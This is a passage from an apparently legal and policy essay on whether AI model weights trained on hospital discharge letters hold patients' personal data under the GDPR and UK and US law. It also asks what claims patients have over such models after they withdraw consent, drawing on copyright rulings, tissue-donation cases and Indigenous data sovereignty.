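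CNIL also distinguishes the model from the system around it. The hospital could restrict access to the weights, give doctors only a drafting tool, limit and log its use, and alter outputs that might identify someone. If attacks on the tool showed an insignificant likelihood of extracting personal data, using it could fall outside the GDPR even though the GDPR still covered the weights. Oddly for the woman, purpose limitation would then govern the storage and copying of the weights, but perhaps not the letters that doctors draft with them every day.

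In CNIL's view, contracts that restrict access can supplement anonymisation but not replace it, so a vendor's promise never to attack the weights would not be enough to make them anonymous. Developers should also repeat their analysis as attacks improve. If a supposedly anonymous model turns out to leak, the developer may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, and in serious cases CNIL can require the developer to retrain or remove the model. A developer that analysed the model carefully is not necessarily at fault if an unforeseeable new attack later succeeds.

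Few hospitals have staff who can carry out such attacks. CNIL's *PANAME* describes an 18-month project with three French partners to build a shared, at least partly open-source software library for testing the privacy of models.

In Britain, the ICO also puts the burden of proof on developers. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* summarises the ICO's 2024 position as saying that developers may not treat a model as anonymous unless they can demonstrate that nobody can identify individuals. They should also design their systems so that a person's data can be identified at every stage, including inside the model. This is hard to do when nobody can tell which part of the weights came from one letter. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) adds that developers who rely on licence terms to keep users compliant must show that the terms contain effective data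 protection requirements and that users meet them.

In October 2026 the ICO published a report on ten large developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. According to DIGIT's *ICO secures better data protection from AI developers* (2026), the report gives the regulator's position on topics including whether these models may contain personal data. The developers have made or promised changes to provide clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards.

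Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that the ICO also acknowledged that current training practices present "technical challenges" for compliance with UK law, and said it was raising these limits of the law with the government. The ten companies include Meta and DeepSeek, which both publish weights. A British hospital that downloads one of their models is therefore using a model whose training may be hard to reconcile with UK law.

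### *EDPS v SRB* and the vendor's copy

The EDPB's test counts the means available to "the controller or another person", which leaves open whose knowledge matters when two organisations hold the same file. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. After Spain's Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a code that only the SRB could match to the name. Several people complained that it had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that it should have.

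The court held that coded data are not automatically personal for everyone who holds them. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. Whether they were personal for Deloitte depended on whether it could realistically identify the commenters, including by cross-checking with other information. Either way, the SRB had to tell commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments, because this duty applies at collection and depends on whether the data are personal for the organisation collecting them. The court sent the case back to the EU's General Court.

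The case concerned ordinary readable comments, not AI, but the court's reasoning suggests that the same weights can have a different status for a hospital and its vendor. Suppose the hospital replaces names with codes before training, and the model sometimes writes out a passage about "patient 20417". The hospital can look up the code or search its letters for the passage to identify the patient, so the weights are probably personal data for the hospital. A vendor that holds only the weights may see the same passage but have no way to tell whom it describes, so the weights could be anonymous for the vendor.

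The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) made a similar argument a year before the ruling. In its view, personal data in a language model is accessed through prompts, and whether anyone is likely to enter a prompt that retrieves it depends on the application. A hospital's billing clerk, who knows when patients had appointments, is better placed to write such a prompt than a vendor's engineer.

The vendor loses this advantage if the hospital left names in the letters, because the model may then supply the name along with the diagnosis. Replacing names with codes may not help much if other details in a letter are enough to identify the patient through local news or social media. The vendor's position also changes if it passes the model on. The court, following an earlier ruling, explained that impersonal data can become personal when an organisation makes them available to someone who can identify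 the people concerned. A vendor that sold the model to clinics in the woman's own district could not safely rely on being unable to identify her itself.

If the weights are anonymous for the vendor, the GDPR does not require the vendor to keep to the woman's terms, and only a contract with the hospital could require it. The hospital should tell patients that the vendor will receive the model, because the weights are still personal data for the hospital.

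### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposed definition, information is not personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information also doesn't become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This last rule would let the vendor that sells to clinics in the woman's district treat the weights as anonymous, although the clinics would have duties of their own.

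In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, arguing that it goes well beyond the court's rulings and would narrow the protection of personal data. A compromise draft among the member states reportedly dropped it the same month.

The Omnibus would also add an exception to the ban on processing health data and other sensitive information, for developers who take measures to keep such data out of their training sets but end up with some anyway. A developer who finds sensitive data in a training set or a model would have to remove it. If that took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data from appearing in outputs or reaching other people. The drafters evidently assumed that a model can contain personal data, contrary to Hamburg's view.

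This exception might cover the developer of the hospital's base model, who may have accidentally collected patients' stories from web forums, but it would hardly cover the hospital, which deliberately trains on health data.

The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and it appears not to have become law by December 2026. In mid-October, Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, wrote in *Mind the gap* that no exception to the ban on processing sensitive data applies neatly or generally to model development, which suggests the new exception was not yet in force. Jameson also describes draft EDPB guidelines on web scraping that interpret existing law and would help developers in fewer cases than the proposed exception. Under these guidelines, incidental and residual sensitive data may fall outside the ban if, among other conditions, the developer did not mean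 to collect them and could not easily have known beforehand that it would. A hospital that fine-tunes on discharge letters could not meet these conditions either.

### California's AB 1008

California settled part of the question by statute. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main consumer privacy law to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files, metadata and AI systems that can output personal information. An argument like Hamburg's, that text stops being personal data when training turns it into numbers, would therefore be difficult to make in California.

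The Californian definition sets no threshold for "capable". If a model produces a person's address once in a million attempts, a European regulator might consider the likelihood insignificant, but the Californian definition, read literally, would cover the model. The law does not specify how a company should test for this, or whether a filter that blocks the address would make the system incapable of outputting it.

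AB 1008 does little for patients' medical records. The consumer privacy law it amended exempts PHI, medical information covered by the state's confidentiality act, and patient data that meet HIPAA's de-identification standard. That law also applies only to for-profit businesses, mostly large ones, which leaves out many hospitals. AB 1008 is more useful for health information that people reveal elsewhere. If a supermarket chain trained a model on its customers' purchases, and the model could disclose that a particular woman buys glucose test strips, she could argue that her right to deletion extends to the model.

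### Two copyright rulings on memorized works

A copyright court deciding whether a model contains a copy of a work must examine the same weights as a privacy regulator. Two courts reached different results on the copyright question within a week of each other in November 2025.

In Munich, GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued, much as Hamburg had, that its models store no specific training data and reflect only what they have learned from the data as a whole. On 11 November, the regional court found that the models had memorized the lyrics, since the matches were too long and complex to be a coincidence. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, even though they took the form of probabilities, because a user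 could make them readable again with a prompt.

German copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court held that the exception did not cover this kind of memorization, because keeping whole lyrics in the model goes beyond analysis. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, which was trained partly on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. On 4 November 2025, the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy under British law.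 But an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and the judge found that these weights never had. In December 2025, the court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA had outputs that matched the lyrics. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it, and did not claim that the weights contained its photographs. Both results depended partly on what the claimant could show, or tried to show, about particular works. A patient would probably have to show something similar about her own records, and she can rarely test a hospital's model herself.

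Neither ruling is authority on patient data, because copyright protects the wording of a work, while data protection covers information about a person. A model can disclose the woman's diagnosis in a paraphrase without copying any protected text, and if it repeats a template paragraph, it may have copied someone's text without revealing anything about her. The copyright in a discharge letter would also normally belong to the doctor or the hospital, not the patient. Both rulings come from national trial courts applying copyright statutes, so they don't bind data protection regulators.

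A regulator could reasonably adopt the Munich court's finding of fact that a text can be present in weights without being stored as text. The EDPB had already accepted this a year earlier.

### The tests applied to the hospital's model

If the hospital trained on the letters with names included, it should assume that the weights are personal data. It holds the letters, its clerks know when patients came in, and it would struggle to show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant for every patient. Under the EDPB's approach, it then has to justify each new use of the weights as it would a new use of the letters.

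Training on coded letters helps the hospital, but it may not make the weights anonymous in the hospital's hands, because the hospital still has the key. It makes more difference to a vendor. Before claiming that the weights are anonymous in its own hands, the vendor would need to attack the model using whatever it could realistically find out about patients, including from public sources. A contract forbidding the vendor to identify anyone would support the claim, because the EDPB counts legal safeguards as part of the context regulators consider, but in CNIL's view the contract would not be enough on its own.

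An adapter makes the analysis somewhat easier because it stores what the model learned from the letters separately from the base model. The hospital could therefore treat the adapter as personal data and restrict who may copy it, without treating the letters as part of the base model. The adapter does nothing alone, but the hospital could not argue that it is harmless for that reason, because anyone who obtained it could download the same base model and combine the two.

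Releasing the full weights to the public would be the hardest choice to defend. The hospital would have to consider everyone who might download them, including people who know the woman, and allow for better attacks in the future. If an attack succeeded, the hospital could correct its own records and notify the regulator, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

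## Whether patients have a claim on what was learned from them

Suppose the hospital tests its model thoroughly and finds that nobody could realistically recover anything about the woman from the weights. The GDPR then doesn't apply to the model, and HIPAA probably doesn't either. But her letter helped shape the weights, and the hospital uses them for work unrelated to diabetes research. Any claim she has on the model must rest on something other than confidentiality, such as ownership, a broken promise or a right to share in the benefits.

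Courts have dealt with similar disputes over blood, tissue and prescriptions, in which a researcher or a company made something new from what patients supplied. None involved a trained model, so they are useful only as analogies.

### Cells, genes and donated samples

John Moore had hairy-cell leukemia, a rare blood cancer. In October 1976 his doctor at the University of California, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had already arranged to take parts of the spleen for research and did not tell him. Over the next seven years Golde had Moore travel from Seattle to give more blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde used Moore's white blood cells to develop a cell line, a population of cells that keeps growing in the laboratory, and the university patented it in 1984. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay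 him and the university at least $330,000.

The Supreme Court of California held in *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990) that a patient, John Moore, could sue his doctor, David Golde, for hiding his research and financial interests in Moore's cells before the procedures that removed them. Moore could not sue for *conversion*, the civil wrong of interfering with someone else's property. The majority doubted that he still owned the cells after they left his body, and held that the cell line was "factually and legally distinct" from them. The defendants were using the line to make lymphokines, immune-regulating proteins that have the same structure in everyone. The majority located the wrong in how Golde obtained the cells, and did not extend it to the cell line made from them.

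This duty to disclose helps the woman less than it helped Moore. The court said a doctor who has no research plans when he recommends a procedure has nothing to disclose. Her doctors wrote the discharge letter to inform her family doctor, and the hospital thought of training a model only later.

The majority also worried that, because conversion requires no fault, a laboratory that ordered a sample in good faith could be liable for what Golde had concealed. A clinic that downloads the hospital's model would be in the same position, but the hospital would not, because it holds the consent forms and can check them before training. The court also left some room for patients who had set a limit. It saw no need to read California's tissue disposal law as allowing scientific use against a patient's expressed wish, although it thought the disclosure rules already protected such wishes.

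Daniel Greenberg and the other parents who sued in Florida had sought out the researcher, Reuben Matalon, themselves. Their children had Canavan disease, a fatal inherited disorder, and the parents gave him blood, urine and autopsy samples, money, and a registry of affected families. Matalon's team isolated the gene in 1993. His hospital patented it without telling the families, then charged royalties and restricted who could test for the disease.

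In *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc.* (2003), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that the families had no property rights in the tissue they had donated, and that the researcher, Matalon, had no duty to disclose his financial plans because he was not their doctor. But it let them pursue a claim for *unjust enrichment*, which arises when someone unfairly keeps a benefit without paying for it. This claim follows the product, since the unfairness lasts as long as the royalties come in. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided what the hospital owed.

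The judge relied on the time and money the families had invested in a joint search for the gene. A patient whose doctor wrote a letter about her has contributed much less. But the woman's case is stronger than the families' in another respect, because she set a condition and the hospital's letter-drafting tool falls outside it. The judge pointed out that the families had set no explicit conditions on the use of the registry and did not claim that Matalon had used the tissue for anything except medical research.

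Patients who give samples to a research institution can keep some rights over them. When the urologist William Catalona left Washington University in St. Louis in 2003, he asked research participants to have their samples sent from its cancer repository to his new employer, and about 6,000 signed his form. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled in *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007) that the participants had given their samples to the university and could not redirect them. They kept only the rights in their consent forms and brochures, which let them leave the study, stop further use of their samples and have the samples destroyed.

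Nobody in that case claimed that the university had taken the samples wrongly, and the participants had waived any right to products developed from them. Some of their forms warned that the university could not recall results it had already obtained. If the same distinction applied to the hospital's model, the woman could keep her letter out of the next training run but would have no claim on the current weights. The comparison isn't perfect, because the hospital runs the model every day, whereas a published result requires nothing further from the university. But if nobody can recover her letter from the weights, they look more like a result than a sample. The US Supreme Court left the ruling on the samples in place, according to Washington University School of Medicine's *Statement on U.S. Supreme Court’s Denial of Certiorari*.

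### What English judges said about anonymised prescriptions

In *Source Informatics*, the English case on the sale of anonymised prescription data, two courts disagreed about whether the purpose for which patients shared their data still limits its use after anonymisation. The data were meant to help drug companies target their marketing. According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, a High Court judge ruled in May 1999 that patients had implicitly agreed to the use of their data for treatment and related purposes, but not for sale to drug companies. On that view, the sale was wrong even though it did not reveal any patient's identity.

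The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in December because the sale did not threaten patients' privacy. CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000) reports that the court also held that a patient owns neither the prescription form nor the information on it. The court asked whether the sale ought to trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience and decided that it should not. Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence* reports that the court called the health department's contrary arguments "wholly unreal". A few months later, an MP asked about companies exploiting anonymous genetic data, and a health minister replied that effectively anonymised data are no longer confidential (Hansard, 2000).

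This ruling opposes the woman's claim most directly. Its reasoning covers any use of the information, including uses that patients would reject, and seems to cover a model that reveals nothing about her. *Patient data ownership*, a legal analysis, offers little more support for a property claim. It says it is unclear whether confidential information counts as property at all under UK law, and cites the view that most legal authority is against treating it as property.

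The Court of Appeal suggested that it might have approached the case differently if the company, rather than the pharmacists, had removed the patients' identities. This may matter for vendors, because a vendor that receives identifiable letters and turns them into an anonymous model has already seen the confidential information. The patient could object to that disclosure, but her objection would concern the letters, not the weights.

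### The Havasupai settlement

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people in the Grand Canyon, obtained more than any of these plaintiffs, but through a settlement. From 1990, members gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, hoping to learn why diabetes was so common among them. The researchers found no genetic link. They and others then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024) reports that an investigation found 23 publications based on the blood, 15 of them unrelated to diabetes.

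Accounts differ on what the donors agreed to. The form mentioned research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which is broad enough to include schizophrenia. *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* states that about 400 members signed it, believing the study was only about diabetes. Kabata writes that the researchers sought no written informed consent and spoke only of diabetes. The geneticist responsible said she had permission for wider genetic studies, according to the *New York Times* report reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010).

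A trial court dismissed the tribe's case and an appeals court revived it, but no court ruled on whether the research was lawful. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members. The joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) also announced a formal apology and the return of the blood. Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case* adds that the university was to hand over the data from the studies. The settlement therefore covered part of what the researchers had derived from the blood, but the announced terms did not include retracting the papers.

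The tribe objected largely to the findings themselves. The migration studies contradicted its account of its origins, and its members found the work on inbreeding demeaning. Removing every donor's name would not have helped, because the papers described the Havasupai as a people. The settlement is a weak precedent. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, note that it left open what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for later, unrelated studies.

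Texas kept about 5 million blood spots from newborn babies and allowed their use in research, including forensic work. After parents sued, the state had to incinerate the spots, as the law professor Hank Greely recounts in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*. This stopped new research on them but could not undo what researchers had already learned.

### Learning from patients as doctors do

Doctors learn from every patient they treat, and nobody expects them to forget a case when the patient moves to another hospital. If a junior doctor is allowed to learn to write better letters by reading the woman's, it seems odd to forbid a model from doing the same. The comparison works best for a model that stays on the wards and helps to care for later patients, as the doctor does. It is weaker for a model that the hospital sells, because a doctor can't copy her experience and license it to an insurer, and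 she remains bound by professional duties wherever she uses it.

Medicine does require consent for some kinds of learning from patients. Larrauri and colleagues point out that therapists who want to record a session to train other therapists need explicit consent on a separate form, and patients may withdraw it at any time. Such recordings are rare, usually fewer than one session a year. By contrast, some digital mental health platforms record every session to improve their models, with much weaker safeguards.

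Another objection is that general knowledge isn't about any particular person. The link between metformin and diabetes doesn't belong to the woman, just as lymphokines didn't belong to Moore. This is a convincing argument against ownership. If every patient owned a share of what medicine learned from her, a single refusal could block the use of a fact that thousands of other records also support. The argument is less convincing for the woman's rare disorder, because the model may have learned how doctors treat it from her letter alone. Even so, a doctor who learned the same thing from a published case report would not owe the patient anything for using it.

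A patient doesn't need to own what was learned from her data to complain that the hospital broke a promise about how it would use that data. Someone who lends a friend a car for a trip to the doctor can object if the friend drives it to a casino, even if the car comes back undamaged. But the patient can make this complaint only against whoever accepted the condition. A clinic that later downloads the model promised her nothing, and a hospital that accepted no limit is in a similar position.

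Some philosophers go further and argue that patients ought to contribute. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, appeal to the duty of easy rescue, the principle that people should help others when the risk to themselves is little or none. They conclude that research on records should not need consent if the risk is minimal. Patients also benefit from treatments that earlier patients' records helped to improve, so refusing can look like free-riding. *Contextual Anonymization for Secondary Use of Big Data in Biomedical Research* cites doctors' pledge in the Declaration of Geneva to share medical knowledge for the benefit of patients, which one could read as a related duty to share data for the common good.

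This argument is strongest in the case considered here, because the woman loses very little privacy to a model that reveals nothing about her. But it depends on the benefit, since a duty to help the sick gives her no reason to help an insurer screen applicants. She could also be harmed in ways other than a loss of privacy, as the Havasupai were. A hospital that thinks its patients have this duty should tell them so before it accepts a consent form limited to diabetes research.

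### Profit and the comparison with Henrietta Lacks

Frieda Eisen, whose son Jacob had Canavan disease, saw what her family gave as a donation to humanity. "Why should they make money on my child?" she asked in Chicago magazine's *Daniel and Debbie Greenberg*. Many patients might feel the same about a hospital that licenses a model trained on their letters. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, the district court accepted that a licence to use trained models could count as payment for records.

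A vendor's profit is a better reason to share benefits with patients than to delete the model. If a vendor earned $4 million from the hospital's model and gave patients a quarter of it, it would pay $25 for each of the 40,000 letters. Few patients would be satisfied with that. A more useful settlement might give the hospital free use of the model or guarantee low prices for public clinics. The Canavan families wanted something similar, since they had expected tests for the disease to be affordable and widely available.

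Larrauri and colleagues compare training data with HeLa cells, which researchers obtained from Henrietta Lacks without her consent in 1951 and which still multiply in laboratories around the world. In their comparison, patient data become similarly "immortal" once a model has learned from them, and reach even further because developers can combine them with other data to draw new inferences. Lacks's estate sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific for unjust enrichment in 2021, and the two sides settled on confidential terms in 2023.

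The comparison with HeLa cells holds for the lack of consent, the endless copying and the unforeseen uses. It fits model weights less well when nobody can recover a record from them. Every HeLa cell carries Henrietta Lacks's genome, so anyone with a sample can learn about her and her descendants. A model resembles HeLa in this respect if it can reproduce patients' letters, but not if it has only learned how to write a letter. HeLa also could not have existed without Lacks, while the hospital could have trained nearly the same model without any one patient's records.

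### Facts about people who refused

A patient who keeps her own record out of training can still be affected by what a model learned from others. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this problem the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). If enough people agree to disclose both an easily observed trait and a sensitive fact, an analyst can learn how the two are related and then infer the fact about anyone with the trait, even if only a small number of people agreed.

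Suppose 2,000 patients let a company train a model on their records, and the model learns that a certain pattern of prescriptions and missed appointments usually means depression. An employer that knows the prescriptions and missed appointments of a woman who refused to take part could use the model to guess that she is depressed. Larrauri and colleagues warn that employers and insurers could use such profiles to identify people with costly conditions, particularly when an employer pays for the chatbot.

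This is a serious harm, but it's an awkward basis for a claim on the weights. Removing the woman's letter wouldn't prevent the inference about her, because the other patients' records support it just as well. The remedy has to be a limit on what the employer may do with the model, and it should protect people equally whether or not they gave any data.

The problem is harder for families because relatives share much of their DNA. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* describes two siblings, one of whom agrees to share her data while the other asks for deletion. It suggests that privacy rights may have to belong partly to families. That would help the woman if her sister's letter revealed their inherited disorder, but it would also let her overrule her sister's choice about the sister's own record. The Lacks family reached a compromise on a related question in 2013. Scientists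 had published the genome of HeLa cells without asking the family, and the US National Institutes of Health agreed to make researchers apply for such data and to give family members a part in reviewing the applications.

### What patients say they want

Surveys suggest that people care about consent but care more about what their data is used for. Grande, Mitra and colleagues (2014), in *The Importance of Purpose*, asked 3,064 American adults to rate how appropriate different uses of health records were, from 1 to 10. Uses with patient consent scored about one point higher than uses without it, and research scored about two points higher than marketing. On average, respondents rated research without consent as more appropriate than marketing with consent.

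Patients' willingness to share data also depends on who receives it. Aggarwal, Farag and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence to Health Care Data*, surveyed 408 patients at a large British teaching hospital. About 78% were comfortable sharing their health data with the NHS and 66% with universities, but only 26% with commercial organisations such as technology companies. About 87% supported AI research on health data in a university, provided that researchers dealt with concerns about privacy and consent. Patients at one hospital may not represent the country, but an older national poll had similar results. In 2014, Ipsos MORI asked about 2,000 British adults whom they trusted with data. According to *A critique of the regulation of data science in healthcare research*, 41% trusted family doctors, 36% trusted the NHS, and between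 4% and 7% trusted insurers, internet companies, telecommunications companies and the media.

These answers are about sharing records, and people might answer differently about a finished model that reveals nothing. Still, they fit the woman's "diabetes research only" better than the Court of Appeal's view that privacy is all a patient can reasonably ask for. A lawful project can still fail if it ignores such preferences. England's care.data programme, which planned to extract family doctors' records every month, collapsed after public opposition. *The social licence for research* uses this case to argue that what is legal and what patients will accept can differ.

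### Separate opt-in and patient governance

Larrauri and colleagues want regulators, insurers and health systems to require a separate opt-in before companies train on therapy data. The opt-in form would have to explain in accessible language which data a company will use, what it will derive from them, what it intends to build and what commercial arrangements it has made. They also mention *meta consent*, in which people choose in advance how they want to be asked about future uses. For example, someone might want to be asked about every commercial project but agree once to all university research.

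They limit the proposal to mental health, where patients often disclose stigmatising details while in distress, and distinguish therapy transcripts from routine care data. A hospital could therefore accept their argument and still train on discharge letters without an opt-in. They concede that the extra form could be a barrier for some users.

An opt-in gives patients a choice before training, when they can still keep their data out of the weights entirely. It can't cover uses that nobody has thought of yet. For those, Larrauri and colleagues propose giving patients leadership roles in governance, including seats on the boards that review data ethics and the panels that audit algorithms, with help from organisations such as the National Alliance on Mental Illness. Such a board could refuse to let the hospital sell its model to an insurer, even if the weights were anonymous. Its power would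 come from the hospital's own rules, so patients would gain little unless the hospital bound itself to the board's decisions.

### Claims that belong to a community

Indigenous peoples have developed the fullest account of how a group can hold a claim over data. *Indigenous data sovereignty* is the principle that a people should govern the collection and use of data about its members, lands and culture. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a community should benefit from the use of its data and have authority over that use. Those who hold the data must be able to show how they serve the community, whose rights and wellbeing should be the main concern from collection to reuse. The principles are not law, but a hospital can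 write them into an agreement.

They grew out of experiences like that of the Nuu-chah-nulth of British Columbia. In 1985 a researcher collected 833 vials of their blood for a study of arthritis. Tribal leaders and each donor had signed consent forms for that study, according to Kabata. The researcher took the blood to Utah and later to Oxford, where other scientists used it to study viruses and human ancestry. After protests, the samples came back in 2004, and the Nuu-chah-nulth set up their own ethics committee to control research on their members.

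Part of their objection doesn't apply to a model. *An Integrative Review of the Barriers to Indigenous Peoples Participation in Biobanking* explains that many Indigenous peoples regard blood and tissue as a link with their ancestors, so mishandling a sample is a wrong in itself. A discharge letter probably doesn't have that meaning. Their concern about what outsiders conclude about the group does apply, and de-identification doesn't resolve it. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* warns that samples without names can still stigmatise a group if researchers keep the group's label on them.

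Suppose 600 of the hospital's 40,000 letters concern members of one Indigenous community, and the model learns to mention alcohol more often in letters about them. If one member withdraws and her letter is perfectly removed, the model would still learn the same association from the other 599, leaving the community's complaint almost entirely unresolved. Porter and colleagues therefore treat a community's withdrawal separately from a patient's. In their example, an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community withdraws approval for using its data in a model that predicts diabetes risk. The hospital's duty to respond may come from a research agreement, an ethics approval or a community protocol instead of data protection law, and the hospital may have to address what the model learned from the whole community.

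A collective right also needs someone to exercise it. In 2010 scientists published genetic data from four San elders in Namibia, who had given their consent on video. San organisations objected that the scientists should have asked them as well. Kabata questions whether those organisations could speak for a people scattered across several countries, and cites research that found San people in South Africa made such decisions without consulting the San Council. A community with a recognised government, like the Havasupai, can more easily settle who speaks for it. Patients who share only a diagnosis have no such government, and an advocacy group with a seat on a hospital's board may not represent patients who never joined the group.

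Community withdrawal can also override individual members. If 50 of the 600 patients wanted their letters to stay in because they hoped for better diabetes care, the community's decision would still remove those letters. Before training, the hospital can reduce this conflict by agreeing with the community on who may withdraw the data, how members can disagree, and what will happen to the model after a withdrawal.

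## What withdrawal requires once a model is trained

A patient may withdraw consent after training as well as before it, but withdrawing afterwards may achieve much less. Suppose the woman gave valid consent for the hospital to train its model on her letter in a study of how well software drafts letters about diabetes. She withdraws a year after the training run, while the study's doctors are still using the model every day. The hospital must decide what to do with her letter, the next training run and the weights it already has. Its duties depend on which rules apply and which permission she has withdrawn.

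### Which permission she withdraws

A patient in a study has often given several permissions, and she can withdraw one without withdrawing the others. CCMO, the Dutch authority for medical research ethics, separates leaving a study from withdrawing permission to process personal data in its *E1c. Questions and answers on the data section*. VHA, the US veterans' health service, likewise warns researchers in its *HIPAA Revocation FAQ* that revoking a HIPAA authorization is not the same as withdrawing from the study. A patient who tells a nurse that she wants to leave may therefore end her appointments and questionnaires but leave the hospital free to use her records.

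If a European hospital relied on its public task instead of consent, the patient has no GDPR consent to withdraw. She can still object to the processing on grounds relating to her own situation. The European Data Protection Board gives a rare disease as an example of such a ground, because it may make a patient identifiable even in pseudonymised data. The hospital may refuse if her data is strictly necessary for research in the public interest, but it would struggle to show that necessity if her data is only one letter out of 40,000.

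### Erasure under the GDPR

If the hospital relied on consent, *Article 7 Conditions for consent* requires it to make withdrawing as easy as consenting. The training run stays lawful after a patient withdraws, but Article 17(1)(b) lets her demand erasure of her data unless the hospital has another legal ground for keeping it. The hospital usually has such a ground for the original letter, because it must keep records of the care it gives. If it has no ground for keeping the copy in the study's training set, it must erase that copy. It must also tell anyone it sent the copy to, such as a vendor, about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

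Article 17(3)(d) exempts research from the right to erasure if erasing the data would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB reads this exception narrowly in its draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until 25 June 2026. In its view, erasing some people's data from a large dataset may well not seriously impair the research. Refusal is easier to justify if a study has few participants or is still following a trend over many years. The hospital would also have to consider the woman's own circumstances instead of applying a general policy. If hers is the only letter about her disorder, the hospital could argue that losing it would spoil that part of the study, even though the same rarity makes her easier to identify.

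The EDPB's reasoning about large datasets works well for the training set, where a letter is easy to delete. Removing the letter's effect from the weights may require retraining, and a hospital could argue that retraining for every withdrawal would seriously impair its research. The draft's discussion of the exception does not cover trained models. Clifford Chance's *How EDPB draft guidelines reshape scientific research under GDPR* (2026) reports that companies increasingly invoke the research rules when they develop AI, so regulators may soon have to consider how the exception applies to these models.

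### Whether running the model is new processing

Erasing the training copy does not settle what happens to the model. According to Porter and colleagues, whether Article 17 extends to trained weights is legally untested. The hospital will say that the model is the finished result of lawful processing, but the woman will respond that the hospital is still using her data whenever a doctor asks for a draft.

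If a hospital's model weights contain personal data about a patient who has withdrawn consent, even storing the weights counts as processing, and her earlier consent no longer supports it. Having trained the model lawfully does not entitle the hospital to keep the weights, just as lawfully photocopying her letter would not entitle it to keep the copy. The hospital would need a new legal basis under the GDPR or have to stop storing the weights.

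The hospital's argument is much stronger if nobody could realistically recover anything about her from the weights. But *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, argues that ceasing to process someone's data logically means the data should no longer affect how the model operates. It adds that, in strict legal theory, a regulator could treat the use of insights the model retains from that data as continued processing.

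That is probably close to what many patients mean when they withdraw, but it stretches the legal definition. If the study published the average blood sugar of its 40,000 patients, the average would depend very slightly on the woman's reading, yet a doctor who cited it would not be processing her data. A rule based on influence alone would cover that average too. Unlike an average, a model keeps producing new text, but that alone does not make its weights information about her.

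An intermediate case is a model that leaks information about some patients, when nobody knows whether she is one of them. The right to erasure covers only data about the person who invokes it. She can't test the model herself, so the hospital should, for example by checking whether the model completes passages from her letter more readily than the base model does. The hospital should run this test before it erases the training copy of the letter, because the test requires the text.

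Regulators have not settled how completely a person's information must be removed from a trained model. Hutson and colleagues think regulators might accept a reasonable effort with the best available methods, provided the model no longer predictably produces that information. They would expect a regulator to find a breach if the model could still produce a patient's home address after the hospital claimed to have removed it. They regard deleting a whole model at one person's request as usually impractical and arguably more than the law requires.

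The hospital's duties also depend on who holds the copies of the model. IAPP's *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised* gives the example of an employee who agrees to appear in printed brochures. Before she signs, her employer should tell her that withdrawing will stop future use but cannot recall brochures already in circulation. If she withdraws, the employer must act immediately on everything it controls, then document and explain what it cannot reach. Copies of the weights that strangers have downloaded resemble the brochures in circulation. The hospital can still stop using the copy on its own server, just as the employer can stop using brochures in its stockroom. If that copy contains data about a patient who has withdrawn consent, the difficulty of recalling the other copies does not justify continuing to run it.

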